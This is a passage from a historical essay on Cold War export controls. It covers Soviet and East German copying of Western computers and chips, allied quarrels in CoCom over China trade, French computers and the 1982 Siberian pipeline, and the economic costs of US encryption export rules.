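A factory in Minsk began regular production of the ES-1020, the first Soviet model in the Unified System family, in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360s. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called the family "effectively a reverse engineering of the IBM S/360 system". Goodman qualified this a year later, writing that the designers had reproduced what IBM's machines did using different parts, and that nobody had ever copied a major computer down to its components.

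Even this looser kind of copying was slow. In most System/360s, a built-in layer of code called the microprogram carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps. IBM had written it for its own circuits, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds. The Minsk designers may have tried to use IBM's microprograms anyway, which could explain why the first ES-1020s failed, and they then had to write their own. An East German model, the ES-1040, eventually ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to run on an ES-1020. Western experts consulted by the CIA judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The programmers left the commands in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

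Reading Western journals could also mislead Soviet designers. They used 12-layer circuit boards in the large ES-1050, probably because so many Western articles had praised multilayer boards, but they had no experience manufacturing them. American engineers had meanwhile lost enthusiasm for multilayer boards because each added layer made defects harder to avoid, and they typically used no more than four layers for a comparable board. Some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation.

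Customers then struggled to use the machines. A factory might be judged mainly on how many central processors it made, less on disk drives and printers, and hardly at all on installation and repairs. A Soviet customer might wait a year for a part, while a repair in the United States took hours or days. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 in a room without air conditioning, where it repeatedly overheated. The institute's computing equipment was in use for three hours a day instead of the required fifteen. According to Goodman, by 1979 the Soviet Union was producing more computers than it could support.

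The evidence from the 1970s only weakly supports the claim that the Ryad decision destroyed a promising native industry. The best native machine, the BESM-6, was for years at least ten times as fast as anything else in Soviet series production, but it was much slower than the American CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Factories built more than 150 BESM-6s between 1965 and 1977, so the Ryad decision did not end its production. Ryad used only a fraction of Soviet computer-making capacity, and separate projects continued for military and scientific users. Some of these also followed American designs. The El'brus-1, a large scientific computer, seems to have been modeled on a Burroughs machine. The Czechoslovaks got their own design into the Ryad family as a political concession, though it was barely compatible with the rest.

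The larger drawback was dependence on IBM's later designs. Once thousands of organisations had programs written for IBM's architecture, Soviet planners could not easily choose another. When IBM introduced System/370 in 1970–71, they began copying it, and the copies reached customers in about 1979. The CIA predicted that the bloc's general-purpose computers of the late 1980s would match Western models of the early 1970s, widening the lag from about seven years to about fifteen. This was partly because IBM was moving more of its operating system into proprietary microprograms, which customers could not simply copy. Goodman was more hopeful, and thought the bloc had in effect built the world's second-largest computer company, with fairly bright long-term prospects.

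### East Germany's clones and its megabit chip

East Germany was among the more advanced electronics producers in the Soviet bloc, and it had copied American designs before Ryad. A catalogue of computers made by the state manufacturer Robotron (Preußler and Weise, 2008) lists 350 Robotron 300s, modelled on the IBM 1401 and 1410, from 1968 to 1972. *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, reports that by 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee was learning that the country trailed the best foreign microelectronics by up to nine years. This lag affected exports as well as prestige, because foreign customers increasingly expected machine tools to have modern electronics.

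The East German government responded with heavy investment and industrial espionage. It also had a secret trading organisation, Kommerzielle Koordinierung (Commercial Coordination), or KoKo, set up in 1966. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, an officer of the Stasi, the state security service, ran it through about 180 front companies in the West. KoKo's main job was to earn Western currency by selling arms, antiques and the freedom of political prisoners, but it also bought embargoed technology.

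Copying worked fairly well for simple processors. In 1980, East German engineers released a clone of the Z80, a popular microprocessor that the American firm Zilog had brought out four years earlier. Their clone of the more complex Z8000 followed in 1984, five years after Zilog's version. Wikipedia's *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt* gives both clone dates and reports that microelectronics received about 7 per cent of East German industrial investment between 1986 and 1990.

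The most ambitious project was the U61000, a memory chip that could hold about a million bits (one megabit). The East German leadership ordered its development in February 1986, and engineers presented working samples to Erich Honecker, the country's leader, on 12 September 1988. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some employees swapped the original chip for a similar one shortly before the ceremony, and a former employee still has the original.

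Park (2019), in *Made in GDR*, an article in the German weekly Jungle World, writes that East German engineers drew their own circuit for the country's megabit chip, which many people assumed was a copy of a Japanese design. The planners had intended to follow the West German firm Siemens, which had licensed Toshiba's megabit design, and Stasi officers obtained the documents. According to Park, the engineers never used them because the design did not suit East German equipment and production lines. East German firms also had to build much of the production equipment, including machines for lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The project still needed Western computers, instruments and ceramic chip housings, which it got through third countries such as India and Vietnam.

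East German leaders thought they had cut the gap to three years. The gap was even shorter measured by first samples, since Toshiba had been mass-producing its chip for only two years by the time of the ceremony. But East Germany was far behind in volume and cost. Each U61000 would have cost about 100 times as much as the Japanese chip, according to Marotz. East German factories made about 35,000 of them in all, and planned to make 100,000 a year from 1990 or 1991. Park puts Toshiba's output at 100,000 a day, so East Germany's total output of the chip equalled about eight hours of Toshiba's production.

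Delay made this worse, because memory chips lose value quickly. Kiel University's *Prize Decay for Memory Chips*, a set of teaching notes, gives a typical price of around $100 shortly after launch, falling to a few dollars within three or four years. A manufacturer that starts two or three years late therefore misses most of the profitable sales, even if its chip is just as good. A secret East German study concluded that the billions spent on the project had not been worthwhile and had held back the rest of the electronics industry.

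Each lag below is the time from the original's first regular production or delivery to the copy's, except for the megabit chip, which never reached mass production.

| Copy | Western original | Original | Copy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotron 300 | IBM 1400 series | 1960–61 | 1968 | 7–8 years |
| ES-1020, first Soviet Ryad | IBM System/360 | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| Second-generation Ryad | IBM System/370 | 1970–71 | 1979 | 8–9 years |
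| U880 microprocessor | Zilog Z80 | 1976 | 1980 | 4 years |
| U61000 memory chip (own design) | Toshiba megabit chip | 1986 | 1988 (samples) | 2 years |

Soviet bloc engineers seem to have caught up faster on single chips than on whole computers, which also needed disk drives, software and repair services. But judging the copies by when they first appeared makes the copying look more successful than it was, because it ignores how many units the factories made, how reliable they were and how much they cost.

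### Whether the embargo caused the lag

The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed their development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes both Hanson and Maurice Mountain, a Pentagon official who ran the programme he was judging. Mountain's estimate of two to five years seems to cover the whole American lead in electronics, including any part that had other causes, so it is better read as an upper limit on what the controls achieved. Galeev and Sastry are more positive about CoCom than Hanson or Mountain, but they do not estimate how much of the gap it caused.

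The hardware provides evidence that the embargo caused delay. The CIA named weak microelectronics as one of the main limits on Ryad, and chip-making equipment was among the things CoCom tried hardest to withhold. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* compares two machines. The Polish ES-1032, completed in 1974 with chips of the Texas Instruments type, performed 180,000 operations a second, while the Soviet ES-1022, completed a year later with Soviet chips, performed 80,000. The museum concludes that only component quality could explain the difference. That seems too strong. Better engineering also helped, since the ES-1033 reached 200,000 in 1976 with the same series of Soviet chips and some special circuits.

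The rival explanation is that central planning caused most of the lag behind the West. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but failed to absorb it. The paper draws on the historian Chris Miller, who blames the strategy of copying. Soviet engineers could start copying a Western production line only once it existed, and by the time they had reproduced it, Western firms had moved on to the next one.

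Planning also gave managers little reason to try anything new. A new process could make a factory miss this year's quota, while success might only raise next year's. Hanson found that managers of chemical plants stayed dependent on foreign suppliers long after the equipment arrived. Some made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified "using both hands, three times counterclockwise". His work therefore supports both sides of the argument, which are compatible because an embargo can further delay a country that would have lagged anyway. Galeev and Sastry also describe waste that had little to do with CoCom. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

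Technology that the embargo hardly touched gives the clearest test of whether central planning was the main problem. If it was, the Soviet bloc should have done badly with this technology too, as it did with IBM's software. The programs were easy to get, but adapting them took years and most customers used them poorly. Hardware problems, including a shortage of computer memory, caused part of the delay, so this case does not completely isolate the effects of planning. It is still evidence against the embargo as the main cause of the bloc's difficulties in civilian computing.

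Factory records would be the most useful evidence on chips. If a Soviet plant and a Western plant had the same American machines, historians could compare the share of working chips each produced. A large difference would show how much the Soviet Union lost after the equipment had arrived, though the embargo might explain some of it, because it also cut plants off from spare parts and the manufacturer's engineers. Records of how long production lines stood idle for lack of a foreign part would help separate the embargo's effect from other causes.

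Changes in the lag over time are less helpful. Western governments tightened their controls after the invasion of Afghanistan, which might have made the gap widen faster in the 1980s. The CIA did forecast a growing lag, but it used information gathered by April 1980, before the tighter rules could have had much effect. The Pentagon estimated from the Farewell papers that the gap in microelectronics had instead narrowed by 1985. However, the CIA was measuring whole computers, while the Pentagon was measuring chips.

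Divided Germany looks like a natural experiment, since both halves inherited the same industrial culture and even parts of the same firms, such as the optics maker Zeiss. Stokes (2000), in *Constructing Socialism*, notes that East Germany began as an advanced industrial economy, so Russian backwardness cannot explain its failure. Most Western scholars blame central planning, but Stokes doubts that the system was doomed from the start and points to East German successes in lasers and space optics. He also warns that the comparison is uneven, because West Germany had three to four times as many people and better coal.

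A bigger problem with using the comparison to test CoCom is that West Germany had both a market economy and free access to American technology, while East Germany had neither. Both differences disappeared at almost the same time. After reunification, the engineers trained for the megabit chip helped attract foreign firms to Dresden, where the American chip maker AMD had invested about $6 billion by 2007. Their later success shows that they could work to a modern standard, but not whether planning or the embargo had held them back.

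Weak absorption of Western technology was probably the larger cause of the lag in civilian computers, and the embargo probably mattered most for chip-making equipment. The Soviet military is harder to judge. It had first claim on the best engineers and supplies, so absorption may have been less of a problem there and the embargo more of one. Goodman conceded that Western observers knew very little about how well the military used its computers.

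This matters for China because its firms absorb technology well. Lind and Mastanduno note that China supplies about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and of its lithium-ion batteries, and that firms such as Huawei and DeepSeek have adapted to limits on chips. They infer that controls will achieve less against China than they did against the Soviet Union. That is plausible in the long run, but the Soviet evidence suggests that controls may achieve more against China at first. Being denied a machine does more harm to a capable firm, which may lack nothing else, than to a factory that could not use the machine well. But the capable firm will get more out of any machine it obtains despite the controls, and is more likely to develop a substitute, so the controls should lose their effect sooner.

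## When allies refused to go along: China trade in 1957, French computers and the 1982 gas pipeline

CoCom's embargo depended on governments with their own exporters, unemployed voters and foreign policies. They had accepted a military embargo, but they were much less willing to follow Washington when it wanted harsher rules for China or tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia. In the 1960s the United States also used its export controls against an ally, France, to hinder a nuclear weapons programme it opposed.

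### Britain drops the China differential

After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States stopped almost all trade with China. The allies did not go that far, but in 1952 they set up a China Committee with the same members as CoCom and a longer embargo list. Galeev and Sastry write that the committee was meant to punish China for its part in the war, while CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower. Officials called the extra restrictions the "China differential".

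The gap between the two lists widened after the fighting stopped, because in 1954 the members made large cuts to the Soviet list and left the Chinese one alone, according to *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* (1957). A British firm could then sell Moscow many goods that it could not sell Beijing, and nothing stopped the Soviet Union from sending them on to China. The British government thought this "farcical", according to *Trade with China* (1957) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

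China did pay more for goods because of the controls. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimated that China would save up to $35 million a year if the allies ended the differential, mostly on overland transport and on the premiums it paid to smugglers and to rubber sellers outside the embargo. That was about 9 per cent of its recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. But the agency did not expect China to obtain many goods it could not already get through third countries.

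The allies weakened the embargo for years before they abandoned it. They requested exceptions for $3 million worth of embargoed goods in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and $79 million in 1956. In late 1956 they mostly used a procedure that let them sell first and notify the others afterwards. The Chinese government also pressured Japan by withholding coal and iron ore.

As early as November 1954, officers who handled trade controls at US missions abroad unanimously reported that the China policy was isolating Washington and weakening its leadership on other matters, according to papers published by the State Department. Under official policy, the secretary of state was to seek changes if the differential became "unduly divisive". But when Britain proposed to drop items on its own, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Harold Macmillan, in a message preserved in the State Department's *Telegram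 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that this would bring about the "collapse of the entire cooperative structure".

By 1957 Macmillan was prime minister and found it harder to wait. The British ambassador reported in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary* that more than 100 members of Parliament from both sides had backed a motion deploring the damage to British exports. The United States added to the pressure in May by putting quotas on imported wool fabrics, which limited Britain's sales in America while Washington was asking it to give up sales in China. Macmillan complained in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that Britain could not live without exports.

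Three weeks of talks in May 1957 came close to a settlement. France proposed to phase out the differential within a year. The United States offered to free many items if the members tightened controls on the rest. A small group of delegations then drafted a compromise, which the United States and most of the others accepted. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, while Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

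On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He expected most other member countries to follow (Hansard, 1957). Time magazine reported that Norway had already done so. The member countries abolished the separate China list in 1958.

The Defense Department wanted to impose limited sanctions on Britain, but President Eisenhower refused and told reporters he saw little advantage in the differential. Macmillan thanked him for keeping Congress and the press quiet. Dulles's prediction proved wrong, because Britain kept embargoing the goods on the Soviet list and CoCom survived for another 37 years.

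The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971. The CIA thought it deprived China of few goods, since other countries sold almost everything that American firms did. The embargo's main effect was to close the American market to Chinese exporters and block money from relatives overseas, which together cost China about $75 million a year.

In the late 1960s the allies accepted a smaller differential, aimed at China's nuclear weapons programme. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025), which draws on archives in several countries, shows that it covered 42 items for which members had simplified the licensing of exports to the Soviet Union but not to China. The allies were soon competing to sell China computers, and by March 1975 they had removed everything except computers from the list. Still, they generally worked through CoCom. In 1972 a Japanese firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka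 take computers to Beijing as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval, so he went without them.

### Computers for the French bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and then began work on a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force under French command alone. The US government opposed any new force outside NATO's control, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made that opposition formal policy. Weapons designers needed very fast computers to simulate explosions, and American companies made the fastest ones.

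The policy left officials to decide how much a given computer would matter. In the mid-1960s they considered whether to block two sales to France. Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, asked whether a refusal would slow the French nuclear weapons programme enough to justify interfering in trade with an ally. He also worried that approval would make the United States look like a major supplier to that programme. The United States withheld large computers from the weapons programme but later allowed civilian users in France to buy them.

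De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. The computer refusals were one motive. Another was that the American company General Electric had taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, which left France with no large independent manufacturer. Under the plan, the government subsidised a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and steered public orders to it. It also founded a research institute, now called Inria.

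CII first built an American design under licence, then developed its own Iris computers. These were mostly medium-sized machines for offices and laboratories, and IBM remained the market leader in France. In 1973 CII joined the German firm Siemens and the Dutch firm Philips in a European computer alliance, Unidata. Two years later the French government pulled out and decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which had an American parent. The research institute was more successful, and its Cyclades network, built in the 1970s, influenced the design of the internet.

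The Plan Calcul did not give French weapons designers a substitute for the computers Washington had refused them. In 1975, nine years after the plan began, they were trying to buy a CDC 7600 from the American firm Control Data. Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the French government attached great practical and symbolic importance to the machine. Washington's earlier refusals did not stop France from testing a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. They may have delayed the bomb, though the designers also had scientific problems that a faster computer would not have solved.

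The 1975 request also drew a protest from IBM. According to papers published by the State Department, the French ordered the computer after the US Defense Department indicated that there would be no problem. IBM then objected because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. It had obeyed the rule for years, and a competitor now seemed likely to profit from an exception.

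### The Siberian gas pipeline

American extraterritorial controls had caused friction before the pipeline dispute. In 1958 Ford's Canadian subsidiary turned down a Chinese inquiry about 1,000 vehicles because US law covered the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Canadian car workers were losing their jobs at the time. The Canadian prime minister complained, and Eisenhower agreed to allow exceptions. In 1971 the Scottish firm John Brown Engineering needed American permission to sell China turbines that used General Electric technology. Gong reports that the Commerce Department promised an answer within two weeks, and the sale went through.

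Ten years later John Brown had a contract to supply 21 turbines for a Soviet pipeline, again using General Electric technology. The pipeline was to run about 4,500 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border. European banks lent much of the money, European factories supplied equipment, and the Soviet Union would repay the loans from gas sales. The pipeline's compressors needed 125 turbines of General Electric's design. Nuovo Pignone in Italy had orders for 57 and AEG-Kanis in West Germany for 47. General Electric made the rotors, the turbines' spinning cores, in the United States.

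In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and arrested leaders of the independent trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and on 29 December suspended American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped delivery of most of the rotors. Caterpillar, an American maker of pipe-laying tractors, lost business to its Japanese competitor Komatsu.

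The order left a gap, because the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make the same rotors. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The extension covered contracts European firms had already signed and designs they had already paid for.

American officials had major reasons besides Poland for wanting to stop the pipeline. They expected it to earn the Soviet Union billions of dollars a year in Western currency, which it could spend on Western technology and on its military. They disliked the cheap government-backed credit that Europe was providing. They also feared that the Soviet Union might threaten to cut off the gas. West Germany had contracted for 10.5 billion cubic metres a year and France for 8 billion. Soviet gas was expected to reach about 30 per cent of West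 German gas consumption by 1990.

European governments pointed out that this would be only about 6 per cent of West Germany's total energy. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 they wanted to depend less on the Middle East, and the Soviet Union had so far been a reliable supplier. They also needed the work. Britain had more than three million unemployed, and John Brown's contract was worth £104 million. European ministers particularly resented that Reagan, under pressure from farmers, had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. His officials replied that grain used up Soviet foreign currency while gas would earn it. The difference was real, but it was not a reason for European workers to bear most of the cost of punishing Moscow.

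British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister said the policy might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. On 2 August the British trade secretary ordered John Brown and three other firms to disregard the American ban, under a 1980 act designed to protect British companies from foreign trade rules. Later that month the French government ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to defy the ban and deliver compressors it had already built. Italy and West Germany also told their companies to honour their contracts.

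These orders meant the companies would break either American law or their own country's. On 26 August a Soviet freighter left Le Havre with three of Dresser-France's compressors. The same day the US government barred Dresser-France and the French engineering firm Creusot-Loire from receiving American goods and technology. It soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment, but extended them to Nuovo Pignone, John Brown, AEG-Kanis and the German pipe maker Mannesmann. Dresser-France also lost its connection to a computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data it used. This was an early example of cutting off a foreign user, in this case one in an allied country, from a computer service.

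Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions and the penalties on 13 November, less than five months after the extension. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their energy needs, credit terms and controls on strategic goods. The French government immediately said it was not a party to any such agreement.

Soviet gas began to reach France under the new contract in January 1984, roughly on schedule. Many of the compressor stations were unfinished, so the line could not run at full capacity, but European demand was weak and the delay hardly mattered. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a judgement that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". Washington could not keep the embargo in place against the opposition of the governments whose firms made the equipment. The wider sanctions lasted only five months, so the episode is not evidence of what a longer embargo would have done.

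The United States got some of what it wanted by negotiation. In 1983 it and other members of the International Energy Agency, a group of Western oil-importing countries, agreed to avoid undue dependence on any single gas supplier. Reagan's supporters argued that the allies would not have agreed to this without the sanctions. They may be right, but the agreement did not change the existing pipeline contracts.

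### Allies that sell and allies that replace

Britain in 1957 and the pipeline suppliers in 1982 kept selling to countries that Washington wanted to isolate. France, through its Plan Calcul, instead tried to end its dependence on American computer suppliers. Continued sales weaken an embargo immediately because the target gets the goods. Developing a substitute gives the target nothing at first, and it may take a decade or fail. If it succeeds, the country imposing the controls loses a customer and the power to threaten that customer.

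If an ally merely keeps selling to the embargoed country, its companies may still depend on American parts, as John Brown did, and Washington can use that to bargain. The ally may also accept new controls when its view of the threat changes. Washington will find it harder to regain influence over an industry built to escape American control, because that industry has investors, workers and often a government that wants to justify the expense.

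A replacement supplier can also start selling to the embargo's target. France had created CII partly in response to American controls, and around 1970 the company licensed its Iris 50 computer to Romania, a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Romania built it as the Felix C-256.

Europe's Galileo satellites were a more successful attempt to replace American technology. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments worried that it could degrade the signal again or cut it off in a crisis, and in 2002 they agreed to build their own system. American defence officials objected, partly because Galileo's planned signals might interfere with military GPS, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2004. Galileo began initial services in 2016, after Europe had spent more than €10 billion. China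 joined the project as a partner in 2003, but was later sidelined and built its own system, BeiDou.

Most new phones use both Galileo and GPS, together with other systems, so Europeans get better accuracy in normal times and a backup if one service fails. An ally can make a cutoff much less frightening without abandoning the American service, as long as it has an alternative that is good enough and already working.

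That is harder to arrange for AI. The June 2026 order cut off allied businesses and governments without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that smaller countries can run AI models on computers they control, but few could train models as good as the leaders'. They say the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. France had a similar problem in the 1970s, when it could build useful mid-range computers but still wanted the largest ones from America.

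Today's allies can turn to open-weight models, an option that France lacked, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies now lead in releasing them. An ally that wants to depend less on the United States may therefore turn to China, the country that American controls are meant to hold back.

### What held CoCom together

Despite these quarrels, CoCom lasted for 44 years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of this to favourable conditions. The United States and its allies made most of the advanced technology, so an agreement among them covered most of the possible suppliers. The members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba renewed their concern about the Soviet threat. They met regularly, and their decisions applied to all members, so no government had to give up a sale only for another member to take it.

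Trade with the Soviet bloc was also small, at most 10 per cent of the members' total. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, adds that this was partly because communist governments chose to limit it. Stalin kept the Soviet Union and its satellites out of the Marshall Plan, and China was largely closed to Western business. These choices left CoCom with less trade to restrict.

An embargo can cause disputes even when total trade is small, because governments hear from the firms and towns that lose orders, and their losses can be large. In 1956 the members of the China Committee together sold China only about $200 million of recorded goods, yet the embargo caused a revolt in the British Parliament. The pipeline mattered a great deal to a few turbine and pipe makers.

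CoCom's members supported a military embargo because they faced a shared threat, but they were unwilling to keep punishing China over a war that had ended or to give up gas because of events in Poland. CoCom worked fairly well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a short embargo list with a mainly military purpose.

Conditions are less favourable for controls on China today. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and these governments differ on what kind of threat it poses. Marks concludes that the United States needs to organise a new CoCom because it cannot control the technology alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* advises against one because a formal group would force allies to choose between Washington and Beijing, and some might refuse to join. The earlier disputes suggest that a new group's purpose would matter more than its formality. Allies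 might accept controls on a short list of military technologies but would probably resist controls meant to slow China's whole economy or punish its conduct elsewhere.

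## Encryption software and satellites: what controls cost the exporting country

Export controls also reduced American firms' sales, mostly in trade with friendly countries. In January 1987 the National Academies panel that had reviewed the Farewell papers estimated that the controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Both numbers made headlines, though the evidence for them was thin. Two later cases, encryption software and commercial satellites, show more clearly how a control can hurt the industry it applies to.

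### The $9.3 billion estimate

The panel took its figures from a consultant's study, Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*. Finan could measure the effect of controls for only one group of products, analytic instruments. CoCom's rules on these instruments stayed much the same while the US government first loosened and then tightened its interpretation of them. Changes in sales therefore suggested that the US interpretation cost 7 to 12 per cent of exports.

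Finan then applied a rate of 10 per cent to American firms' exports under individual licences to CoCom countries other than Canada. He used somewhat higher rates for other Western countries, half the rate for exports under bulk licences, and a tenth of the rate for goods that needed no application. He based these adjustments largely on interviews and his own judgement. He estimated $5.9 billion in lost sales to the West. For the Soviet bloc, he assumed American firms would otherwise have won half their usual share of the market, which added $1.4 billion. He calculated job losses by multiplying the $7.3 billion total by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars of exports.

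The other $2 billion came from paperwork, refused licences, and lost profits and research spending. Profits and research spending come out of sales, so adding these losses to the lost sales counts some of the money twice. Finan called his result an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought it was probably too low, because it left out long-term effects such as small firms never trying to export.

The losses fell mostly on trade with friendly countries because, by Finan's estimate, they received about 97 per cent of licensed trade. Licensing delays and the American re-export rules gave a West German buyer a reason to choose a Japanese computer instead of an American one. The Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* that the panel repeatedly heard on a trip to Europe that companies were switching to other suppliers. The companies disliked the delays, but they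 worried more that the United States had become an unreliable supplier, especially after the pipeline sanctions.

Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw export controls, dismissed the panel as a group of interested parties. It included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but its chairman had run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A former defense secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA also took part, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

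Lichenstein (1987) argued in a Heritage Foundation paper, *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, that companies greatly exaggerated their lost sales. In 1984 the government refused licences on security grounds for only $58 million of exports, less than 0.03 per cent of the total. But most of Finan's estimate concerned customers who bought elsewhere because of delays and conditions, which a count of refusals doesn't include.

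In a rival calculation, the Pentagon estimated that access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the Soviet advances. If so, the controls might have saved the United States as much as they cost. The panel doubted these figures, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them.

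More basically, the $9.3 billion measures lost sales, which overstate the loss to a country. In *Export Controls*, a paper for Congress, Elwell (2000) explained that when a firm loses an export order, its workers and machines usually go on to make something else, though less valuable. Elwell estimated from studies of other trade barriers that the real loss was 5 to 35 per cent of the lost sales. For Finan's $7.3 billion, that would be roughly $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. By the same reasoning, many of the 188,000 jobs would have been replaced by jobs elsewhere.

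Elwell thought export controls most likely cost the United States $2 billion to $4 billion in 1995, in a $7.3 trillion economy. A large economy can easily absorb controls that seriously harm one industry. The cost could be much larger if firms that lose foreign sales spend less on research, but Elwell considered this effect very uncertain.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. The most thorough study of these controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its committee found that officials mainly wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, because they expected it would eventually make foreign communications harder to read. The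 licensing process also let officials see what companies were developing and influence it.

In 1992 the government agreed to apply lighter export rules to mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits. Public-key methods, which two computers use to agree on a key, need much longer numbers for the same security, and the government limited those to 512 bits. Banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get licences for stronger encryption. The committee could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

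Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. Someone who tries keys one by one will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them.

In January 1999 a team that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, tested more than 240 billion keys a second (EFF 1999). At that speed, finding a 40-bit key would take about two seconds on average, and finding a 128-bit key would take about 22 billion billion years, more than a billion times the age of the universe.

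Using a 40-bit key instead of a 128-bit key usually saved companies little computing, according to *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996). The paper recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

Programmers soon showed publicly how weak the exported products were. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, recovered the contents of an order form sent through the export version of Netscape's web browser. The later searches in this table include some for 56-bit keys used with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in the 1970s for its own unclassified data.

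| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | about 120 workstations and a few larger machines | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | about 250 machines, mostly idle | 3.5 hours |
| 1997 | 56 bits | volunteers' computers, over the internet | 5 months |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | volunteers' computers, over the internet | 39 days |
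| July 1998 | 56 bits | one purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | the same machine and volunteers' computers | 23 hours |

The National Research Council described the first two searches, and Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist, recorded the third. The times for the volunteers' searches come from CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*. EFF took less than a year to build the machine used in the last two searches.

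The searches were also getting cheap. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 circuit card could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, at eight cents a key over the card's lifetime. They estimated that a company could find a 56-bit key in three hours with $300,000 of custom chips. EFF, a small non-profit group, built a slower machine at a similar cost, and foreign intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

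### How the software spread

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon left the country. Programmers abroad helped write the next version, which used a Swiss encryption method with 128-bit keys. American authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years over the export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

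The export rules applied to software on a disk but not to the same software printed in a book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned several thousand pages, did a great deal of proofreading to correct the errors, and turned the text back into a working program. This was legal because the code had been exported in print.

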